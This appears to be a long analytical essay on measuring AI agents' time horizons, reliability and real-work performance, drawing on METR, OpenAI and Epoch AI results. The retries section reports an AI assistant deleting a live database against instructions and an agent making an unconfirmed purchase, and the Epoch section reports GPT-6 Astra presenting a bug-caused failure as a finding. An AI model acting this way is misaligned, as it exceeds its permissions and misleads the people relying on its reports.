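In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Making models answer immediately, without tools or written reasoning, is one way to see how much their single answers have improved since then.

Researchers have estimated time horizons for such answers from a suite of 37 benchmarks that includes mathematics, puzzles and questions about code. They put GPT-5.5's 50% horizon at three minutes, with a range from under a minute to about an hour. GPT-6 Astra was harder to measure because it scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the suite had few long problems. The usual fit on the 31 benchmarks with very short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but the data did not give a useful upper limit.

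To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a range from eight minutes to an hour. A critic objected that Astra's results gave no reason to expect it to fail every problem longer than two hours, and would say only that the horizon was probably above eight minutes. The critic is right that the estimate depends mostly on the assumed failures.

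The raw scores are better evidence. Astra answered 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems correctly, against 39% for GPT-5.5, and its average gain across the suite was 19.5 percentage points. So the models inside agents are improving quickly, which counts against the idea that recent progress comes mainly from the software around them. But even an hour is a small fraction of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best agents. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of what agents can do depends on written reasoning, tools and chances to correct mistakes.

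Task length is also a poor guide to when an unaided answer is safe to use. On individual benchmarks, Astra's 50% horizon ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to more than two hours for spotting sabotage in another AI's actions. In the fit with the imaginary benchmarks, its 80% horizon was a minute and a half, about a twelfth of its 50% horizon.

### Checking, retries and several agents

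A workflow can be more dependable than the agents in it if something catches their errors. Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability p, and a checker passes a share a of correct results and a share b of wrong ones. If the workflow repeats the step until the checker passes a result, and the tries are independent, the chance that the accepted result is correct is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

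The table applies this to an agent that gets 80% of steps right and to a workflow of ten such steps. The figures for the checkers are invented.

| Checker | Correct results passed | Wrong results passed | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80% | 11% |
| Program with thorough tests | 95% | 10% | 97% | 77% |
| Model with the agent's own blind spots | 95% | 90% | 81% | 12% |
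| Model that favours confident mistakes | 70% | 90% | 76% | 6% |

Thorough tests multiply the workflow's success rate by seven and require about 1.3 tries per step. Checking with a model that has the agent's own blind spots adds almost nothing, and a checker that passes mistakes more readily than correct work makes the result worse. This is one reason agents have been easier to use for software than for work that has no tests. If an agent solves each task either every time or never, as GPT-5 tends to, even a perfect checker is of limited use, because retries don't help with the tasks it never solves.

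Using several agents raises the same problem of shared errors. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all misread the same instructions, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. If the agents err independently but are each right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

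When agents divide a job, they can lose details at each handover. If each handover has a 2% chance of a harmful omission, the chance of completing five without one is about 90%. Dividing the job is worthwhile only if the smaller jobs are easier by enough to offset this added risk.

Retries are also dangerous when a step has effects outside the workflow. An agent that issues a refund, loses its connection and tries again may pay the customer twice. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases that no later check could have prevented. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. To prevent such actions, a company has to restrict the agent in advance, for example by giving it a copy of the database to work on.

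Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread widely despite their uneven reliability because programmers review the output before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant when someone checks its work but unacceptable when it works alone.

### What forecasters infer

People who expect exponential growth to continue see dependability as mostly a matter of time. At the pace of November 2026, agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about eight months after they reach 50%, or almost 14 months after if the 50% time horizon is 14 times the 80% horizon, as METR first estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. That delay is modest for work that tolerates one failure in five, but we can infer little from it about work that needs 99.9% success.

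A widening gap between the two horizons would support some people's case for faster growth, because an agent approaching an unlimited horizon would have a flatter and flatter success curve. One model near the top of its task suite is too little evidence to establish that this is happening. The 80% figures have also fallen short of at least one fast forecast. When GPT-5 was released with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdko's post noted that *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve put the figure at four hours by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was still at about an hour.

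Sceptics put more weight on the gap between success and dependability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest. Time horizons could keep growing even if dependability stays weak, since agents can solve longer tasks half the time while users still have to check everything. But weak dependability could limit how much agents speed up AI research, and therefore their own improvement, if researchers spend much of the time they save looking for mistakes.

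METR already attempts every task six times, so it could test much of this by publishing two figures for each new model, grouped by task length: the share of tasks solved in all six runs and the share solved at least once. If agents are becoming dependable as fast as they are becoming capable, the task length at which each share falls to a given level should grow at the same rate.

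## Whether gains on automatically checked tasks carry over to other tasks

Repeated runs show how consistently an agent passes a test, but not whether the test covers everything the agent's user wants. For example, a program can check whether a script converts a set of files correctly, but it can't determine whether the next programmer will understand the script or whether the company should have converted the files.

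Almost all the evidence for exponential growth in time horizons comes from checkable tasks, where a program can determine whether the agent succeeded. If progress is slower on judgment tasks, which an expert must assess, agents could reach a one-month horizon on METR's scale and still be poor at much of what people do in a month.

### What reinforcement learning can score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes. A program can score code in seconds, but expert judgment is much slower. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) rated criticisms of philosophical positions by hand, spending about 5 to 15 minutes on each short one. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person 83 working years. A choice of research direction is even harder to score, because it may take months to find out whether it was good.

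If reinforcement learning caused the faster growth since 2024, that growth may not extend to work that programs can't score. Epoch AI gives this warning about the acceleration it found, which came mostly from programming and mathematics. The warning also applies to METR's time horizons, since a program scores every task in TH1.

But training on checkable tasks could make models better at other work. An agent that learns to test its assumptions while repairing software might do the same in a research project. METR has studied whether this happens by measuring performance in other subjects and on messier tasks, and by evaluating finished code and, most recently, judgment.

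### Time horizons in other subjects

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks from models' published scores. Where a benchmark has separate scores for easy and hard questions, the paper fits a success curve in the usual way. If there is only an overall score, it assumes the average slope from METR's own suite, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, this second method gives horizons within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%.

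In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's tasks. Those horizons were doubling every two to six months. The doubling time on METR's tasks, about four months since 2024, was in the middle of the group.

Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. At four months per doubling, closing that gap would take 21 to 27 months, so computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It was the only series that didn't come from a benchmark, but driving software is a poor guide to language-model agents.

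On some benchmarks, a time horizon was not meaningful because longer tasks were hardly any harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Long videos might just contain more irrelevant footage, so the researchers also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark that records how much of each video matters. The length of the relevant footage also made almost no difference. A question about a film may take only a few steps to answer, however long the film is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed stopped predicting models' success once the models answered most of the questions correctly.

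This is good evidence that exponential growth is not limited to METR's software tasks. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that require judgment, because almost all the benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, although their subjects differ. METR acknowledges that companies can easily raise benchmark scores through reinforcement learning, because running and scoring such tasks usually costs little. METR did not know whether agents' horizons on real tasks were only shorter by a constant factor or were also growing more slowly.

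Many of the human completion times were also rough estimates. For one mathematics contest, the researchers estimated them from how long contestants should spend on each question. The benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues had already scored the longer tasks in METR's own suite on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Agents did worse on messy tasks than their length alone would predict. Each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points.

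However, agents improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that performance on messy tasks lags behind but grows about as fast. But METR's tasks aren't very messy. They had about three of the 16 features of messiness on average and never more than eight, whereas the team thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how fast agents are improving at work that only an expert can assess.

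### Code that passes its tests

In software, automatic checks can be compared with human judgment on the same piece of work. A program can test whether a code change does what it should, and an experienced programmer can then decide whether it is good enough to use.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025. The agent worked on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. Staff excluded several runs in which the agent had found the original human solution online.

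The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, about the rate expected from its one-hour time horizon. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without further work.

| Problem | Share of the 11 runs that failed the tests | Share of the 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
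| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing submissions had almost as many problems outside the main function as failing ones. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing submission, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. So the agent's work had some value, but much less than you would expect from its test score.

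Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed, so it is less striking that none of them were acceptable. If half of all passing submissions were acceptable, a sample of four would still include no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

#### What the maintainers rejected

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better study. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it into the project. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes addressed 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the standard set of software repairs. They were written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All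 five models are now at least a year old.

The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. To see how much they disagreed with earlier reviewers, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Models scored about 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than on the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The tests rarely rejected valid changes. METR also had the maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid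 change for only one issue.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one way, because they had a single attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on models' abilities. But other conditions favored the agents, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and the tasks were small. The human changes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

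For forecasts, the growth rates matter more than the gap. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

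A constant delay could also produce a difference of this size, for example if a model's odds of passing the tests quadrupled every year and its odds of satisfying a maintainer followed the same path a year later.

| | Passes the tests | Satisfies a maintainer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 11% | 22 |
| After one year | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| After two years | 89% | 67% | 22 |
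| After three years | 97% | 89% | 8 |

In the first year, the test score rises by 33 points and the maintainers' score by only 22, although agents are improving equally fast by both standards. The real scores were in a similar range, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet passing the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. So the study shows that test scores overstate the quality of agents' work, but it can't show that quality is improving more slowly.

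### METR's judgment tasks

In these coding studies, an expert judged work that a program could also test in part. METR has since turned to tasks with little that a program can test. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

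In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months on automatically checkable tasks. They also included judgment tasks, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Two of the results on these tasks are public in some detail.

#### Designing an evaluation

METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, a task close to the work those researchers do themselves. METR staff scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something important, be hard but not impossible, and resist cheating. A program can check that the scoring code runs, but not whether the results would be informative.

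According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Faisal reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably a little lower than what METR would need in practice, since even the best designs weren't useful.

Two labels aren't enough to work out how fast the models improved, because nobody outside METR knows how far below the standard the earlier models were, or how much better a design must be before researchers would use it. The standard is also high, since METR's staff specialise in evaluations and might reject most designs from capable outsiders too.

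#### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, which was one of the five tests that METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset contains 951 criticisms of written positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each criticism from 0 to 1 on clarity, correctness and several other qualities, and then gave it an overall rating.

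The dataset is based on the idea that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can still often agree that an objection to it is bad. One position in it is a supposed derivation of a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral assumption is in the second premise, which covers her beliefs about what people ought to do. Claude Opus 4 called the objection excellent and gave it 0.9.

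Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two criticisms of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the main human rater considered far apart. Random ratings have an error of 0.173 on this measure, compared with 0.158 for GPT-3.5, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5. Newer models were generally better at this task, even though nobody can write a program that decides whether a philosophical objection succeeds.

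However, letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, both small changes compared with the margins of error. The team's best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

That guess may be right, but the experiment only partly tests it. A model with its reasoning switched off has still been through the same reinforcement learning, which may have improved its judgment in both modes. Comparing models trained in different ways is more informative, but those comparisons give conflicting results. OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 and the ordinary model GPT-4.1 in the same week of April 2025, and o3 had a clearly lower error, 0.094 against 0.127. However, the reasoning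 and ordinary versions of one Qwen3 model, which were trained separately, had almost the same error, 0.138 and 0.139.

The scores are imperfect measures of judgment. Models wrote most of the weak criticisms and the researchers wrote most of the long, strong ones, so a model could score fairly well by recognising the style. The scores could also understate a model's judgment, because a model that reasoned better than the main rater would lose marks whenever the two disagreed. All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier.

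### A constant delay or slower growth?

Few people dispute that agents do worse when experts judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. People disagree about whether agents will improve on expert-judged tasks at the same rate as on automatically checked ones, after a delay, or more slowly.

Suppose agents now have a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours on judgment tasks, a tenth of their horizon on checkable ones. The 2.7-hour figure is invented, since METR has not published a time horizon for judgment tasks. At the November pace, the horizon on judgment tasks would be one year behind the horizon on checkable ones.

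| Horizon in hours | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | 27 | 270 | 2,700 |
| Judgment tasks, one year behind | 2.7 | 27 | 270 |
| Judgment tasks, doubling every 7 months | 2.7 | 9 | 29 |

If progress on judgment tasks trails progress on checkable tasks by a constant delay, agents would pass a one-month horizon on judgment tasks during 2028. If the horizon on judgment tasks instead grows more slowly, it would still be less than a quarter of a month at the end of 2028, when the horizon on checkable tasks would be longer than a working year.

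The case for a constant delay rests mostly on METR's earlier comparisons. Computer use was two years behind other subjects and growing about as fast, and agents improved at similar rates on messy and clean tasks. In the 2025 coding study, METR saw agents make decent but incomplete progress toward the softer goals, such as good documentation, and thought agents might be improving on these at a similar pace. A delay can also be fairly short. On METR's success curve with β at 1, an agent that completes 60% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 90 minutes. If a stricter standard halves its success rate to 30%, the horizon falls to 26 minutes, a loss of 1.8 doublings, or about six and a half months at the November pace.

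People who expect slower growth can reply that nearly all of those comparisons involved tasks a program could score or at least partly test. Reinforcement learning loses its main advantage without an automatic score, so the boost it has given to checkable tasks since 2024 may be largely missing from other tasks. If so, progress on the two kinds of task diverged around 2024, and earlier data would not show it. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 only "on verifiable tasks".

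Progress on tasks that can't be checked automatically depends largely on whether language models can replace human experts as judges during training. METR argues that if models can usefully score messier work, the gap between these tasks and automatically checked ones is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But a bad judge would make matters worse. If developers had used Claude Opus 4 to score philosophical criticisms, for example, they would have rewarded the objection about Aunt Dahlia. Later models make fewer such mistakes, so training with AI judges could become practical rather suddenly, and judgment tasks might then catch up. However, a model is least useful as a judge on the tasks where its own judgment is weakest, which are also the tasks where it most needs training.

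The evidence for a gap is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in growth rates. The only results from pure judgment tasks are a ranking of old models and a change between two labels, which show improvement but not its rate. Forecasters can apply METR's trend directly to checkable work, but they should allow for both curves when forecasting the automation of whole research projects, because that depends on the last skills agents acquire. If an agent does the checkable part of a project well enough 95% of the time and the judgment part 30% of the time, it completes about 29% of projects, and perfecting the checkable part would raise that to only 30%.

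### Why there are so few measurements

The most direct way to compare the curves would be to give the same judgment tasks to successive models for several years. Experts would have to score old and new work together, without knowing which model produced it, because their standards might otherwise drift. They should also score work by people who had a known amount of time, so that METR could convert the results into time horizons and see how often human work fails by the same standard. In the example above, the two curves for judgment tasks differ by a factor of three after one year, which is within METR's usual error, and by a factor of nine after two years.

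This would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. That is most of the cost for checkable tasks, because a program can score every later model almost for free, but for judgment tasks experts must also assess each new model's work. If METR made its usual six attempts at each of those 50 tasks and each result took an hour to assess, every new model would require another 300 hours of experts' time.

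Experts also disagree. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. METR would therefore need several opinions on each result, or many more results, to detect a modest difference in growth. So far it has only a few judgment tasks, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, told *MIT Technology Review* that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

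Repeating the maintainers' study with the models of late 2026 would take less work, since the method already exists and part of the work is still scored automatically. METR would need harder issues if newer models pass nearly all the old tests, and it would need to compare changes in the odds of success instead of percentage points. Even then, it would learn about code quality but not about the choice of research directions.

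AI companies could test carry-over directly by training a copy of a model with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone. Experts would then compare the two models' work on judgment tasks without knowing which model produced it. If the copy improved greatly on the checkable tasks and hardly at all on the others, that would be strong evidence that progress on judgment tasks follows a separate, slower curve. This test wouldn't require waiting for several generations of models.

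## How agents perform on the work of companies and researchers

Real assignments mix parts that a program could check with parts that need judgment, and nobody designed them as tests. AI companies have recently begun to publish how often agents complete assignments from the companies' own researchers. The success rates have risen fast but are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest.

### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

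The most detailed figures come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents affect the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
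| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

The human times are estimates. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company produced its earlier figures by using an agent to classify how researchers' tasks had ended, and by sorting the tasks by how long a human would probably have taken. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the success rates in the two editions don't form a single series.

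Leaving out unclear outcomes can bias a success rate in either direction. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in work with vague goals, so a rate that excludes them describes the better-defined part of research.

The standard is also strict because it requires that nobody intervene. In the September edition, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that over 70% of these tasks succeeded with or without help. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition of an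 intern includes working under human direction.

#### What researchers choose to delegate

The rise since March is harder to interpret than the October level, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have changed. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and inference code, and agents succeed at the rates above. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents have not improved.

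The bias can also hide progress. Suppose monitoring makes up 60% of the tasks researchers give agents and inference code makes up the rest, and agents succeed on 60% of the monitoring tasks and 10% of the inference code tasks. Their overall success rate is 40%. If researchers then become more ambitious and monitoring falls to 20% of the tasks, overall success could drop to 36% even if the agents improve at both kinds of task.

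Both kinds of change probably happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, researchers used agents more for every type of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring, where agents do well. They also delegated longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this shift, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. The doubling from 23% to 46% may therefore overstate or understate how much agents improved.

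### Comparison with METR's 27 hours

Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at 27 hours. To put OpenAI's October results on the same scale, we can draw METR's success curve through them, placing each success rate at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.83 and 5.66 hours):

β = [ln(0.46 / 0.54) − ln(0.35 / 0.65)] / ln 2 ≈ 0.66

50% horizon = 2.83 × (0.46 / 0.54)^(1/β) ≈ 2.2 hours

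That is about a twelfth of METR's figure. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents' performance on OpenAI's assignments would be 13 months behind their performance on METR's tasks. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a typical slope (β = 0.8) should complete about 86% of tasks that take 2.83 hours, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%.

### Naam's comparison at 80% success

The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at a higher success rate and found a wider gap. He used data from OpenAI and figures that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon to estimate that agents' 80% horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's trend, extended to the same companies' models, gave horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

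The OpenAI figure is easy to reproduce from the curve above:

80% horizon = 2.2 hours × 4^(−1/β) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

For the other side of the comparison, Naam estimated each model's time horizon from its score on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Models with higher ECI scores have generally had longer horizons. At recent rates, the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year while the horizon grows tenfold, so each extra point corresponds to an expected horizon about 18% longer.

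Naam also compared the companies' results with the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose horizons were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Those ratios are evidence against the scenario's superexponential curve, but not against METR's measurements, which are also far below that curve.

#### Is the index misleading?

Naam answers the objection that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, because it covers many subjects while the researchers' tasks are mostly technical software work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and 164 on a version limited to software. If the two versions use comparable scales, the lower score would divide the expected horizon by 1.4 and reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about 24. The general score would have to be about 21 points too high to account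 for the whole gap, and 21 points is a year and a half of progress.

But the conversion also looks too generous compared with METR's own results. Naam's converted figure for OpenAI is nine hours. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours if the ratio between the two is one-fifth, as it has been for most models, or 1.9 hours if it is one-fourteenth, as METR first estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing nine hours with 5.4 or 1.9 reduces the gap from 33 to about 20 or 7, so the index conversion could explain a factor of about two to five.

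#### Could Anthropic be far ahead?

Anthropic may have much better agents than OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best agents can do. But a gap between companies can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam calculated each expected horizon for the company's own model.

Naam also estimated the best 80% horizon at any company on 1 September. The estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points above GPT-6 Astra on the software index. If each point corresponds to an 18% longer horizon, that lead amounts to a factor of 1.6. An unreleased model might have a larger lead, but the lead would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 133.

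Anthropic hasn't published success rates like OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work of developing its models in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It shows fast growth, but it can't be converted into a time horizon.

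#### Impossible tasks

Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or getting a result from data that don't contain it. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. If OpenAI's data include them, even a perfect agent's measured success rate would stay below 100%.

The next table shows the October curve fitted again after removing a fixed share of the tasks in both length ranges, on the assumption that those tasks were impossible.

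| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Remaining gap to nine hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 33 times |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes | 21 times |
| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes | 12 times |
| 30% | 5 hours 39 minutes | 77 minutes | 7 times |

This objection could explain much of the gap only if impossible tasks are common. Agents completed 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% can have been impossible. The share could be higher for more experimental work. OpenAI could measure it by asking experts to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

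#### Whose working time?

How well the human workers know the code may matter as much as any of these differences. METR's human times come from skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on issues from METR's own software. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If they are closer to the times of researchers who already know the company's code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could correspond to 80 minutes to almost five hours on METR's scale.

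The factor of 2.3 by which ErnestScribbler thought METR's horizons could be off would alone leave most of the gap.

Together, these explanations could account for the whole gap at OpenAI. Factors of two from the index, three from impossible tasks and six from the human times multiply to 36. But nobody has measured the last two factors, so the calculation shows only that METR's and OpenAI's results could both be right.

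A manager deciding what to delegate cares about how long the work would take the company's own staff, and also has to deal with impossible requests. So whichever explanation is correct, Naam is right that, for this purpose, METR's horizon greatly overstates the length of assignment an agent can finish alone.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This claim has much weaker support than the one about level, as fitting the same curve to OpenAI's success rates for March shows.

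| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.8 months |

The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time hardly grew, while the length at which they succeed 35% of the time grew almost as fast as METR's horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months. The growth rates differ because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the success curve (β fell from 1.0 to 0.66). A flatter curve crosses 80% at a much shorter task length.

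These 80% horizons depend on extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes, which magnifies small errors. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, completing 31% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, the 80% horizon would have been 32 minutes, and the doubling time at 80% would have been about five months.

Impossible tasks could also make growth at 80% look slow. As agents get better, these tasks make up a larger share of their failures, which holds the success rate down. If 20% of the tasks were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the rest grew from 19 minutes to 44, a doubling time of six months.

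The figure of 26.7 hours for 1 September is also poor evidence that the gap is growing. It is an extrapolated 80% horizon, which would normally be shorter than a 50% horizon, yet it is about as long as the 50% horizon that METR reported in November. The extrapolation therefore probably gave a longer horizon than METR would have measured.

OpenAI's data are therefore consistent with agents lagging their results on METR's suite by roughly a year, with somewhat slower growth at 50% success. But the data include only two success rates from each of two months, on tasks that researchers chose, which is too little to distinguish this pattern from a steadily widening gap. Naam is right that such data should carry more weight as companies publish more of them.

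### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gave six models the same tasks from its own work, so changes in what people delegate don't affect the comparison. The tasks cover five categories and include designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade each result against a list of requirements, using the standard they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means the model could take over the task.

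In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October round, averaging 65%. They describe the task as failed because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment or a feel for the house style.

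In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its code could run without errors and still produce a false conclusion, and a reader who couldn't see the details might well have believed it. When asked for a graphic, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow.

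*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in November met the standard yet. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two had roughly the same ECI score, which is another reason to be careful with Naam's conversion. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

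The scores don't measure how close the models are to doing the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model would meet all ten about 1% of the time; at 82%, about 14%; and at 95%, about 60%. The number of tasks that Epoch AI could hand over to a model might therefore stay near zero for several generations and then rise quickly. Real requirements aren't independent, so the rise should be less sudden.

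Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. In an earlier trial by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, AI failed every task from his own job. Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

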